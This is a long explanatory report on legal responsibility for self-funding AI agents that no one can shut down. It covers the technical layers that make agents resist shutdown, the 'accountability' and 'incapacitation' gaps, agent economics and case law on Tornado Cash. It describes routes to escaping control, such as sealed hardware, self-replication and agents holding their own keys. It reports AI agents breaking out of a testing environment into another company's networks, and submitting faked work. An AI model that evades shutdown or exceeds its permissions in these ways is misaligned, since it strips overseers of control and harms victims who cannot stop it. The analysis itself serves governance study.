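# Who answers for an autonomous AI agent that no one can shut down

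## What it means that no one can halt an agent

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as making payments or sending messages, without a person approving each step. Most agents run on computers that a known company controls, and that company or its customer can switch them off. Some people have begun to release agents that hold their own cryptocurrency, spend it on computing, and run on networks that no single party controls. People harmed by such an agent may find nobody to sue, or may find somebody who can pay damages but cannot stop the agent.

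In an invented case, a software engineer in Leeds writes a trading agent, gives it a wallet holding £20,000 of cryptocurrency and sets it running on rented machines in several countries. The agent pays the rent out of its profits. It trades unremarkably for four months. Then it starts posting false news about an obscure digital token, sells its own holding as the price climbs, and leaves several hundred buyers with combined losses of £300,000. The buyers trace the agent to the engineer, who admits everything and would gladly turn it off, but who kept no copy of the key to the wallet, cannot get into the machines, and never built an off switch. The agent keeps trading and may do the same thing again.

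The engineer is the agent's deployer, the person or organisation that sets an agent running. A deployer may have had no part in building the underlying model. The agent is self-funding because it earns the money that pays for its computing. It is also unhaltable because no single party, including the person who released it, can stop it alone.

### The technology

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, uses booking a holiday as an example of what an ordinary agent does. A person asks for a trip within a certain budget. The agent breaks the goal into steps, picks a destination, searches for rooms, and books the flights and hotel through a web browser, perhaps after negotiating with the hotel's own agent.

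The owner of an AI agent and the company that supplies its model can usually each shut it down. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people involved with decentralized agents, explains that the program typically runs on a central host and calls a company's AI model, for a fee, at every step. The owner can stop the agent at any moment, and the model company can stop it by banning the account. Using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, removes the company's control. Removing the owner's control takes more technology, much of it from cryptocurrency.

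A blockchain is a transaction record shared by many computers. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes blockchains as tamper-resistant ledgers that usually have no bank, company or government in charge. In normal operation, nobody can alter a transaction once the network has recorded it.

Cryptocurrency is money that exists as entries in such a record. The owner's wallet contains a private key, a secret number that authorises payments, and whoever holds the key can spend the funds. The SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a staff bulletin from the US securities regulator, warns that nobody can change or replace a private key, and that an owner who loses it loses the funds for good. Many owners leave their keys with a custodian such as an exchange, and a court can then order the custodian to block the account. The Leeds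 agent holds its own key, so there is no custodian for a court to order.

People can also store programs on a blockchain. These are called smart contracts, though many have little to do with legal contracts. The Ethereum blockchain's guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, compares them to vending machines, where the right money and the right button always produce the snack. A smart contract can hold funds, it runs as written, and by default nobody can delete it or reverse what it has done.

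A smart contract's author can still arrange to keep some control over it. A companion guide, *Upgrading smart contracts*, describes several methods. In the most common one, users deal with a contract whose code never changes, and that contract passes each request to a second one, which does the work. Whoever can replace the second contract can change what the whole arrangement does. A stop key is a retained technical power to pause, change or end a smart contract or an agent. One person may hold it, it may require signatures from any four of seven people, or it may belong to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO is a group that governs shared software or funds by token votes, often without a registered company. Some designs impose a delay before any change takes effect, which gives users time to withdraw their money but also slows urgent repairs. Many arrangements are therefore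 possible between an agent that one person can stop in a second and an agent that nobody can stop.

An AI model will not fit inside a smart contract. Ethereum limits a single contract to 24 kilobytes, and a contract cannot look up facts about the outside world unless another program supplies them. The model has to run on ordinary hardware, whose owner could read the agent's private key out of its memory. A trusted execution environment prevents this by running the agent in a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It can also produce a cryptographic proof that the code inside is the code the deployer published. The owner can still shut the machine down, but an agent with a surviving copy and money in its wallet can continue on another owner's machine through a decentralized compute network, a market in which many independent owners rent out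 computing power under rules enforced by software.

People deliberately build agents that no one can halt. Hu and colleagues write that supporters trust such agents because no human operator can manipulate them. For example, a deployer without access to the agent's wallet cannot steal its contents. The same lack of access prevents a deployer who finds a dangerous fault from fixing it.

### Autonomy and resistance to shutdown

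The Leeds agent has two properties that are easy to confuse: it acts without instructions, and nobody can stop it. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes them. It defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent operates without continuous human direction, and sovereignty as the degree to which no outside party acting alone can end its operation. Hu and Rong do not use "sovereignty" to mean that the agent has a right to continue.

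Autonomy and resistance to shutdown can exist separately. An agent that handles a shop's correspondence on a commercial cloud service might choose its own words and grant refunds for weeks without anyone checking. It is highly autonomous, but the cloud company can end it with a click. A smart contract might have a single rule, which forwards a tenth of every deposit to an address written into its code. It makes no plans or choices, but if its author kept no stop key, the author cannot stop it, even after learning that the address belongs to a thief.

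Resistance to shutdown comes mostly from an agent's surroundings. Hu and Rong point out that the same program has no resistance on a central cloud but a great deal inside sealed hardware on a decentralized network. Resistance can also be partial. Truth Terminal, a chatbot associated with a cryptocurrency fortune, depended on a social media account that the platform could suspend, whereas even the deployers of agents on a platform called Spore.fun cannot terminate them. In practice, autonomy and resistance to shutdown also reinforce each other, since an agent that can find and pay for a new host by itself is harder to stop than one that waits for a person to move it.

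Autonomy and resistance to shutdown cause different legal problems. Autonomy makes it hard to assign fault for a harmful act, because no person chose the act and perhaps no person could have predicted it. Resistance to shutdown causes problems even when fault is clear. For example, a deployer who admits fault still cannot obey an order to stop the agent.

### Two gaps, and what a rule needs in order to work

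In a second paper, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026), Hu and Rong name two ways law can fail to govern such a system. One is an accountability gap, in which nobody can identify a responsible person, and the other is an incapacitation gap, in which a responsible person is known but cannot stop the system.

The Leeds case has only the incapacitation gap. If an anonymous deployer had put the same agent on an ordinary cloud service, the buyers would face only an accountability gap. They would have nobody to sue, but the cloud company could close the account the same day. Hu and Rong give Tornado Cash as a real example of an incapacitation gap. This program for concealing the source of cryptocurrency kept running after a court sent one of its founders to prison.

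An accountability gap is a factual problem, in which the victim does not know whom to accuse. Other writers use similar phrases for different problems. Philosophers have long discussed a "responsibility gap", in which people built and ran a machine but could not foresee or control what it learned to do. The Law Commission writes of "liability gaps", in which no person is legally liable for a harm. This can happen even when every participant is known and present, if all of them took proper care. The Commission adds that this is not always wrong, since many harms in ordinary life leave nobody liable.

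Behind the two gaps lies an account of how rules work at all. According to Hu and Rong, a rule addressed to people presupposes four things:

1. There is an identifiable person or organisation to whom the rule applies. Anonymous deployment removes this. Courts have experimented with serving papers on unknown wallet holders by sending them a digital token, but delivery of that kind does not tell anyone who the holder is.
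2. Somebody can detect whether that person has complied. Sealed hardware gets in the way, because even the owner of the machine cannot see what the agent is doing inside it.
3. Some authority has jurisdiction over that person. Decentralized networks cross borders, and activity can move when one country tightens its rules, as Bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021.
4. The person can understand the rule and act on it, and doing so changes what the system does. The Leeds engineer meets the first half of this condition and fails the second.

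These conditions apply to rules set in advance as much as to punishment afterwards. A licensing scheme needs somebody to apply for the licence, and a compulsory safety assessment needs a developer to submit to it. Hu and Rong conclude that addressing rules to people is a "category error" for fully decentralized AI, and that control has to come from the design of the networks agents run on.

Hu and Rong also argue that either gap alone is enough to defeat rules of this kind, which goes too far. They measure the law against four aims of criminal justice (retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation) and leave out compensation. If a court orders the Leeds engineer to pay £300,000 and the engineer has a house to sell, the buyers get their money back while the agent is still trading. The survival of Tornado Cash shows that a prison sentence did not switch off a program already running.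 It does not prove that deterrence fails, because deterrence is aimed mainly at people who have yet to decide whether to release such a program. Hu and Rong's argument is strongest on the narrower problem of stopping a system that is already loose. It therefore helps to ask of any rule both whether it gets victims paid and whether it stops further harm.

### The legal tools

The buyers cannot sue the agent. Only a legal person can be a defendant, which means a human being or a body with legal personality, such as a company. The Law Commission states that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, took the same view in July 2026. An employer is often liable for an employee's wrongs even if it did nothing wrong itself, but SCL's *UKJT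 says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce rejected any parallel rule for AI. A claim has to rest on something that a legal person did or is answerable for. American law also treats AI systems as things, and according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed statutes that prevent judges from deciding otherwise.

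A court has several remedies against a person, including damages and injunctions. Damages are money the defendant must pay to the victim, and they are worth only as much as the defendant can pay. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if they are too poor or too well hidden for anyone to collect from. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it, with punishment for disobedience. It works only if the defendant is able to obey. Hu and Rong observe that no one may be technically able to carry out an order to terminate an agent on decentralized infrastructure, however willing they are.

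Most criminal offences require proof of a state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors and learns that false statements bring in more money, but no employee reads the messages. To convict the company of knowingly or recklessly misleading investors, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew the statements were false, or that it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. Proving what the software "knew" would not satisfy either test.

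Liability for harm usually depends on fault. In negligence, the most common form, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a foreseeable type of harm. The Taskforce expects negligence to be the main route to compensation where the victim and defendant have no contract, as with the Leeds buyers and the engineer. Under strict liability, defendants must pay for harm even if they were not careless. English law applies strict liability to defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but SCL reports that the Taskforce reads the Act as typically covering AI only when it forms part of a physical product, such as a household robot. A trading agent is pure software, so the Act would generally not cover it, although the Law Commission is reviewing the rules.

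### Four cases

How much these tools can do depends on whether anyone can identify the deployer and whether the deployer kept a stop key. If the deployer is unknown, it also matters whether the agent relies on an intermediary. An intermediary is an identifiable business or operator whose service the agent uses, such as an exchange, a computing provider or the issuer of a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency that tracks the value of ordinary money). Four combinations of these facts serve as test cases for every mechanism discussed below.

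| Case | Deployer | Stop key | Intermediaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Known | Deployer holds one | May or may not use them | Neither |
| B | Known | None | May or may not use them | Incapacitation |
| C | Unknown | None that a court can reach | Uses them | Accountability; intermediaries may be able to interrupt the agent |
| D | Unknown | None that a court can reach | Uses none | Both |

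The Leeds story is case B. If the engineer had kept a stop key, it would be case A, and a court could order the engineer to use it. In case C, the buyers cannot find the deployer, who released the agent under a false name, but they can find the registered company that runs the exchange where the agent sells its tokens. In case D, the deployer is just as hard to find, and the agent trades only through smart contracts without stop keys, holds only coins that no company can freeze, and rents its computing from a network with no operator to receive a court order.

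An agent can move between cases. When investigators identify an unknown deployer, the agent moves from case C to case A if the deployer kept a stop key, or to case B if not. A deployer who destroys the only stop key immediately moves the agent from case A to case B. An agent also leaves case D as soon as it needs something that only an identifiable business sells.

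## How self-funding agents run and how close they are to being unstoppable

When the Leeds agent sells a token, its AI model chooses the sale, and the program around the model writes an instruction and signs it with the private key. An internet connection carries the instruction to the computers that maintain the blockchain, which record it. All of this happens on rented machines whose owners expect payment. The agent depends on the people who operate each of these parts, so it is only as hard to stop as those operators are to reach.

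### The layers beneath an agent

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong divide this equipment into layers. The table follows their account, with separate rows for the model and the keys because different people may control them.

| Layer | Who operates it | What the operator can see | What the operator can interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables and internet routing | Telecoms companies and internet providers | Where traffic goes, but not the content of encrypted messages | One customer's connection, though traffic can often take another path |
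| Blockchain | Thousands of independent validators, the computers that check and record transactions | Every payment, but often not the person behind it | Almost nothing alone; a large majority together can change the rules |
| Compute market | Software matches jobs to machines that many separate owners supply | That a paid job is running | The owner's own machine |
| Sealed hardware | A chipmaker designs it and the machine's owner runs it | Nothing inside the sealed part | The owner can cut the power; the chipmaker cannot reach in remotely |
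| Model | A company, if the model is closed; anyone with a copy, if it is open-weight | Every request to a closed model; nothing once others run their own copies | A customer's access to a closed model |
| Keys | Whoever holds them, which may be only the agent | The wallet's contents | Any holder can move the funds |

Nobody listed in the table sees the whole agent. Hu and Rong argue that accountability disappears as one moves up the layers, because every operator has a legitimate reason not to answer for what happens above it. They compare a cable company to a highway authority, which does not answer for where drivers go. The comparison is fair as a point about blame, but it matters less for stopping an agent, because once someone identifies the machine, its owner can cut the power without knowing what it is running.

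Validators have the least individual power, because if one leaves out a transaction, another can include it. Stopping a smart contract against its own rules takes agreement across the network. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) gives the best-known example, the disputed change to the rules of the entire Ethereum network that was needed in 2016 to halt one contract, an investment fund called The DAO.

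Control over the model varies more than control over any other layer. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong separate the model from the "harness", meaning the instructions, memory and tool permissions that turn a model into an agent. A deployer can keep the harness and replace the model. Switching to an open-weight model puts the agent beyond the model company's control. Some models have no single company behind them, such as one with 72 billion parameters that strangers trained together over the public internet.

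### Resistance as a spectrum

Hu and Rong ask who could decisively intervene if an agent had to stop. There may be one clear answer, several partial ones, or none. They call the resistance of the underlying systems "infrastructural hardness" and treat it as a spectrum, with centralized services at one end and systems that even their developers cannot override at the other. Hu and Rong list six properties that push an agent towards the hard end:

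- Many computers in many places run it.
- It alone controls its keys and other essential resources.
- Changing its settings requires agreement from a dispersed group.
- It has enough money to survive the loss of any one supplier.
- Nobody can alter its code after release.
- Earlier design choices make later changes difficult.

Hu and Rong give no units for hardness and no way to weigh one property against another, so readers can use the list as questions to ask about an agent, but not to rank two agents that score well on different properties.

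If an agent cannot work without one company's model, that company can stop it, however widely its machines are spread. In the governability paper, Hu and Rong argue that partial decentralization at several layers compounds until no single point of intervention can govern the system. That is true only if the agent can replace every supplier that might refuse to serve it. Hu and Rong acknowledge this in *Sovereign Agents*, writing that an agent gains protection from each layer but remains vulnerable to failures at any of them. Someone trying to stop an agent therefore most needs to know which supplier would be hardest for it to replace, and how long that would take.

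### Four levels of independence

An agent running on infrastructure that is very hard to shut down will still stop if it cannot pay its bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines money and infrastructure in a four-level scale.

1. **Tool-assisted agents** can browse the web, run code and use other services, but a human sponsor supplies their accounts, computing and money. Closing the program or cancelling its credentials ends them.
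2. **Economically self-sustained agents** hold their own funds and earn enough to cover their costs. They still depend on a particular host, or on an account tied to somebody's identity.
3. **Replication-persistent agents** can rent new machines, transfer their keys and memory, and carry on there without human help. Closing one copy leaves the others running.
4. **Fully self-sovereign agents** can also revise their own strategies, tools and code as conditions change, test the revisions, and withdraw the ones that fail.

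An agent can therefore be self-funding without being unstoppable. A Level 2 agent with a million dollars in its wallet stops when its host closes its hosting account. The Leeds agent would reach Level 3 if it could rent a replacement whenever one of its machines went offline.

Qu and colleagues say that persistence at Level 3 becomes practical when new copies appear faster than anyone can remove them. That condition compares average rates, but chance also affects whether the agent survives. Suppose removals happen three-quarters as often as new copies appear. In the standard mathematical model of a population that multiplies and dies off, a line of agents that begins with one copy still has a 75% chance of eventually dying out. If it begins with ten copies, the chance is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. Removal is therefore far more likely to succeed while copies are few. These figures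 assume that each copy multiplies and fails independently, but a shared flaw or supplier could bring them all down together.

A deployer may keep some control over the copies through money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns. In the second, all the copies share a wallet that the developer set up, so the developer can cut off their funding by emptying it. In the third, each copy keeps a working balance and passes part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear first, because both pay the developer. A developer who takes a regular income from an agent will find it harder to argue that they had given up control of it.

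### Breaking even

Level 2 begins when an agent breaks even. Over some period, such as a day, its expected revenue must at least equal its operating costs:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

A self-funding agent pays to run its AI model (inference), use outside services (tools), rent computers and storage (cloud), and move cryptocurrency (transaction fees). It also wastes money on failed attempts (retries).

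An invented agent earns $40 a day. It spends $22 on inference, $3 on tools, $8 on cloud, $1 on transaction fees and $4 on retries, which comes to $38, so it clears $2. If its revenue slips by more than 5%, it runs at a loss. A 10% rise in the price of inference has the same effect, because it takes the day's costs to $40.20. A 20% fall in that price would more than triple the surplus, to $6.40. The AI company Anthropic made a cut of that size in November 2026. As Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported, the price of its Fable model fell from $10 to $8 per million tokens of input, and from $50 to $40 per million tokens of output. (A token here is a short piece of text, and has nothing to do with the digital tokens that people trade.)

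An agent with irregular income needs a reserve as well as a profitable trade, because it can run out of money even if it breaks even on average. Another agent earns $400 on one day in ten, at random, and nothing on the other days, so its average is also $40 a day. With $200 in its wallet and costs of $38 a day, it can pay for five days, and there is a 59% chance that it earns nothing in that time.

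The formula has no term for harm. When the Leeds agent's buyers lost £300,000, the only effect on the agent's accounts was higher revenue. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent adjusting its behaviour to raise revenue may drift into illegal work if that pays better, even when its deployer released it for a harmless purpose. They think safety training can make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

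An agent that runs out of money may still be revived. Hu and Fangting write that an agent on a blockchain cannot die, only go bankrupt. It freezes when it can no longer pay, and anyone can revive it by adding money to its wallet, even decades later or after its deployer has died. This is true of the wallet, which lasts as long as the blockchain does. But the model and the agent's memory also have to be stored somewhere, usually for a fee, so reviving a long-frozen agent may take more than a payment. Still, a supporter with a little money can keep a loss-making agent running indefinitely.

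### Truth Terminal, Freysa and Spore.fun

Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, began Truth Terminal as performance art. The chatbot ran a social media account and managed a cryptocurrency wallet. It asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Supporters then launched a token called GOAT, whose total market value peaked at $1 billion. That value was not income the agent could use to pay its bills. Truth Terminal relied on the platform X for its account and on other people for its Bitcoin, as Hu and Rong point out.

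Freysa controlled only a prize fund, in a contest whose rules its designers had set. People sent it messages trying to persuade it to release the money, and persuasion was the only way anyone could change its decision. Hu and Rong use Freysa to show that an agent's resistance to human control can be limited to a single decision. They do not report whether Freysa or Truth Terminal is still running.

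Spore.fun was still operating in May 2026, according to Hu and Rong, and its agents had by then produced five generations of offspring. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a decentralized compute network that uses sealed hardware, developed it as a contest among AI agents. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes the rules. Each agent has its own token. When the token's total value reaches a threshold ($500,000 at the time), the agent can produce two "child" agents. Holders of the parent's token vote on what the children will be like and what they will do. If the value of an agent's token falls below a minimum, the agent "dies" and the money left in its wallet goes to its parent.

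Hu and Rong claim that even the deployers cannot terminate these agents, inspect them or take their money. The sealed hardware supports the claims about inspection and money. The claim about termination is more doubtful, because an agent whose host is switched off survives only if another machine takes over. The agents rely on the network their creator came from, and if the machine owners there stopped hosting them, they would need to find somewhere else to run. Hu and Rong base the termination claim on how the system is built and do not describe anyone trying to shut it down.

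The agents can end. The rules of the contest provide for it, and Hu and Fangting cite a study that recorded agents going extinct under market pressure. Token holders could together end an agent by selling their tokens, and in principle one person with a large enough holding, possibly the deployer, could do it alone. Token holders also have a say in how agents begin. Hu and Rong write that the population can grow without any human deciding to create new agents, but the voting rules let token holders influence what each new agent is.

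The deployer of a Spore.fun agent appears to have no off switch for it, which puts an agent with a known deployer in case B. But the agent still depends on buyers for its token and on machines that will host it. Qu and colleagues reach a similar view of Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, noting that most such systems have one source of income, usually the sale of "meme coins" (tokens whose price rests on online enthusiasm), and that a change in a platform's policy could cut it off. Spore.fun's agents also show that the four levels need not come in order, since they can reproduce, as at Level 3, while their Level 2 finances remain fragile.

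### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI acted without permission but remained easy to stop. According to Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, the agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's internal testing environment to reach the open internet, then got into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. No human knew of this or approved it. The agents' weights (the numbers that make up a model) stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. The agents did not copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain other machines, so as a last resort someone could have found the right computers and unplugged them.

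The newsletter calls these agents rogue but not sovereign. They had a great deal of autonomy but almost no resistance to shutdown. The incident is an example of case A because a known company ran the agents and could shut them down. A Spore.fun agent, by contrast, may break no rules and still have no owner who can switch it off. The incident also shows that, even in case A, a company won't stop its agents until someone notices a reason to. By the time anyone at OpenAI could have acted, the agents had already entered another company's systems.

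The newsletter calls sovereign agents inevitable and predicts that agents that are both rogue and sovereign will appear sooner or later. Its author reports having met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release such agents deliberately, which is good evidence that somebody will try. Whether the agents last depends largely on whether they can earn enough money to keep running.

### Whether agents can earn their keep

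In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. Their main evidence included a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on freelance work. That result dates from 2025, and newer models have scored far higher.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed, including architectural plans, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project is worth $200 and the mean is $632.60. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and count a success if a reasonable client would accept it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's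 figures. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) compares that result with 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The test's budgets allow a rough estimate of the fee an agent would need to break even. In July the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time and was paid only for acceptable work, it would have needed an average of about $950 per accepted project ($150 divided by its 15.8% success rate). Opus 4.8, an older and cheaper model, succeeded on only 8.3% of projects, but its limit was $50, so it would have needed about $600 and was closer to breaking even. If Fable 5.2 also spent $150 a project, its 41.3% success rate would lower the necessary fee to about $363, which is more than the median project pays but less than the mean.

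This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Many projects cost less than the limit, which would make the agents look better. But agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper projects, and the test leaves out much of the work of running a business, since it supplies the brief and files and excludes projects that involve dealing directly with a client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in this and similar tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job. An agent running its own business would have to find clients, agree terms and get paid, often through platforms that ask who is behind an account.

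Agents also tend to overrate their own work, which raises the cost of retries. The Center for AI Safety found this and had a second agent criticise each project before submission. Its automated judge accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.25%. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator rather than from the 3D model it was supposed to have built. A self-funding agent might send such work to a paying client, with no employer to catch it first.

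Tests on office work give similar results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

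The strongest models are expensive for an agent on a small budget. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on one widely used set of tests, which is more than the invented agent spends on inference in a day. Qu and colleagues mention a cheaper model, MiniMax M2.5, whose maker says it costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $24 for a full day.

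Few figures exist for what agents have earned in the open market, and most of those don't include costs. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly ten cents a post and $29 a day, which would not cover the invented agent's $38. They know of no thorough test that measures revenue and costs together, and they accept that the difficulty of making a profit helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

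They also argue, reasonably, that an agent does not have to be good at everything to survive. It can rely on one profitable niche, or work only when conditions suit it, and falling prices will give it more options. Hyperdimensional expects competition among agents to push pay for legal online work down to subsistence level, and guesses that many self-sovereign agents will therefore survive by committing or assisting crime, where margins can be higher. The newsletter's author is unsure what the balance between legal work and crime will be, and thinks it depends partly on laws and institutions.

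## How courts have treated software that nobody controls

The closest precedent for the Leeds agent is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It uses no AI and makes no plans or choices, but its developers gave up the power to change its central parts, and thieves went on using it. American and Dutch judges have since had to decide whether a government can blacklist such code and whether the people who wrote it are criminals. Other American judges have dealt with groups that run software by token vote and claim to have nobody in charge. None of these rulings would bind an English court hearing the Leeds buyers' claim, but they show how judges respond to a defendant who says the software cannot be stopped.

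### How Tornado Cash worked

Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who learns that a wallet belongs to a particular person can read the wallet's whole history. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a decision of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, explains how Tornado Cash hid the link between wallets. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), to a "pool" contract and receives a secret password. Whoever has the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. An observer could easily connect the two wallets if only one person used the pool, but with thousands of users there are many deposits and withdrawals of the same size, and the observer cannot match them.

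Ethereum charges a fee for each withdrawal, and a user who sent ether from the old wallet to the new one to cover it would still reveal the link between them. Third parties called relayers prevented this by paying the fee and deducting it from the withdrawal, along with their own charge.

Many people had lawful reasons to use the mixer. One of the plaintiffs in *Van Loon* wanted to give money to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and another used it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his physical address. Criminals also used it. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), an English summary from the Dutch judiciary, the North Korean hacking organisation Lazarus Group stole $625 million from the game Axie Infinity, and almost $450 million of that went through Tornado Cash.

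Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched the mixer in 2019 and at first could update the pools. They gave up that power in May 2020, in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. The District Court of Oost-Brabant (2024), which later tried Pertsev, found that they did it by setting the pools' operator address to zero, which left no operator. In December 2020 they handed the rest of the project to a DAO whose members voted with a new token, TORN. The DAO could start new projects and adjust optional features but could not change the pools.

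Tornado Cash was therefore only partly beyond control. Nobody could change the pools, but the developers still maintained a website that made them easy to use, and the contract that registered relayers could still be changed. From early 2022, that contract collected a fee on most relayed withdrawals and paid it to people who had locked up their TORN to vote. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether responsibility should depend on the unchangeable pools or the changeable parts around them.

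### The sanctions and *Van Loon*

In August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs sanctions for the US Treasury, blacklisted the mixer Tornado Cash. It listed the website and 37 smart contracts, then three months later replaced that list with a list of 53 Ethereum addresses. OFAC relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an "interest". It treated Tornado Cash as an organisation run by its DAO, and the smart contracts as that organisation's property, and did not claim that North Korea owned the mixer.

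Six users sued, and they lost in 2023. *No Place to Hide*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the trial judge's view that a smart contract is a type of contract, and so a type of property, even if nobody can alter it. The judge also thought the DAO had an interest in the contracts because they generated fees for it.

The appeals court reversed that decision in November 2024. Judge Don Willett, writing for the court, started from the ordinary meaning of property, which is something a person can own. An owner can normally keep other people out, but nobody can keep anyone out of the pools. The North Korean thieves could withdraw their deposits even under sanctions.

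The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which list contracts and services "of any nature" as kinds of property. Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that a user who sends money to a pool is dealing only with software. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, as Ethereum's own guide does with smart contracts in general. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it. He also rejected the claim that the pools were a service, because a service in this sense involves human effort, and classed them as tools that people use to provide one.

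The decision covers only contracts that nobody can change. Willett noted that developers could disconnect the changeable ones if they chose to comply with sanctions. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction, or whether it had an interest in the pools. He acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the Treasury's power, and said that only Congress could fix them. The sanctions reduced the mixer's use but did not end it, and the Treasury lifted them in March 2025.

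This reasoning would be harder to apply to an AI agent. The pools exist on the blockchain itself, but an AI model runs on hardware that somebody owns and can unplug, like the vending machine. The coins in an agent's wallet also look more like property than the pools do, because whoever holds the private key can stop anyone else from spending them. Willett's reasoning applies best to the immutable smart contracts that an agent might trade through.

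### The conviction of Alexey Pertsev

Dutch investigators arrested Pertsev two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 the District Court of Oost-Brabant convicted him of habitual money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The charge covered 535,809 ether, worth about $1.2 billion, from 36 thefts.

Pertsev's lawyers argued that the thieves had done the laundering and that he had no influence over smart contracts that ran by themselves. The court rejected both arguments. It found that Tornado Cash itself carried out the concealment, because the software cut the link between deposit and withdrawal. Under Dutch law, a person can commit the crime of hiding the origin of stolen property without holding the property, so the users' control of their deposits was no defense for Pertsev.

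The court then held the three founders responsible for what the software did. They had designed it, built it through their company and spoken for it in public. The court did not accept the software's autonomy and immutability as an excuse, because the founders had deliberately chosen those features. It wrote in its English summary that if Pertsev had wanted the power to act against abuse, "then he should have built it in".

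Handing control to the DAO did not help Pertsev either. The DAO could not alter the pools, so the founders had no remaining power over them to transfer. The court also did not believe that the founders had really given up their other powers. The three founders and two investors received 3 million of the 10 million TORN tokens, and a major proposal needed only 25,000 votes to pass. Few other people voted, and the team sometimes made changes without consulting the members. Pertsev also gained when other people used the mixer, because holding TORN had become a source of income.

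The prosecution still had to prove intent. Dutch law counts it as intent when a defendant knows there is a considerable chance of a crime and goes ahead anyway. Pertsev and his colleagues discussed thefts in their chat groups. They learned of the Axie Infinity theft on 29 March 2022, a week before the stolen ether began to arrive. Police forces and private individuals wrote to ask for help, and the founders drafted a standard reply saying they could do nothing.

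The team had taken some steps against abuse, but the court gave them little weight. One tool let users prove where their money came from, but thieves could choose not to use it. In April 2022 the team began to block sanctioned wallets from the website. A thief could get round this by moving the money through another wallet first, and Pertsev told the court that he had known the block would not stop hackers.

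The conviction therefore rests on designing a mixer without controls and continuing to develop and promote it for two years after giving up control of the pools. The court pointed out that Pertsev could have distanced himself from Tornado Cash, stopped promoting it and reported the criminal deposits. It did not have to decide how to treat a developer who published the same code, stopped working on it and never learned how people used it.

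Critics think the reasoning would apply to that developer too. Foundation, a company that sells Bitcoin wallets, argues in *Tornado Cash Developer Convicted* (2024) that it would make the developers of any unstoppable tool liable forever for all of its uses. Those developers would include the people who maintain Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Judith de Boer, Pertsev's appeal lawyer, makes a similar argument in *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), a report from DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for decentralized finance. She says that nobody storms the manufacturer's office when a criminal uses a car to get away.

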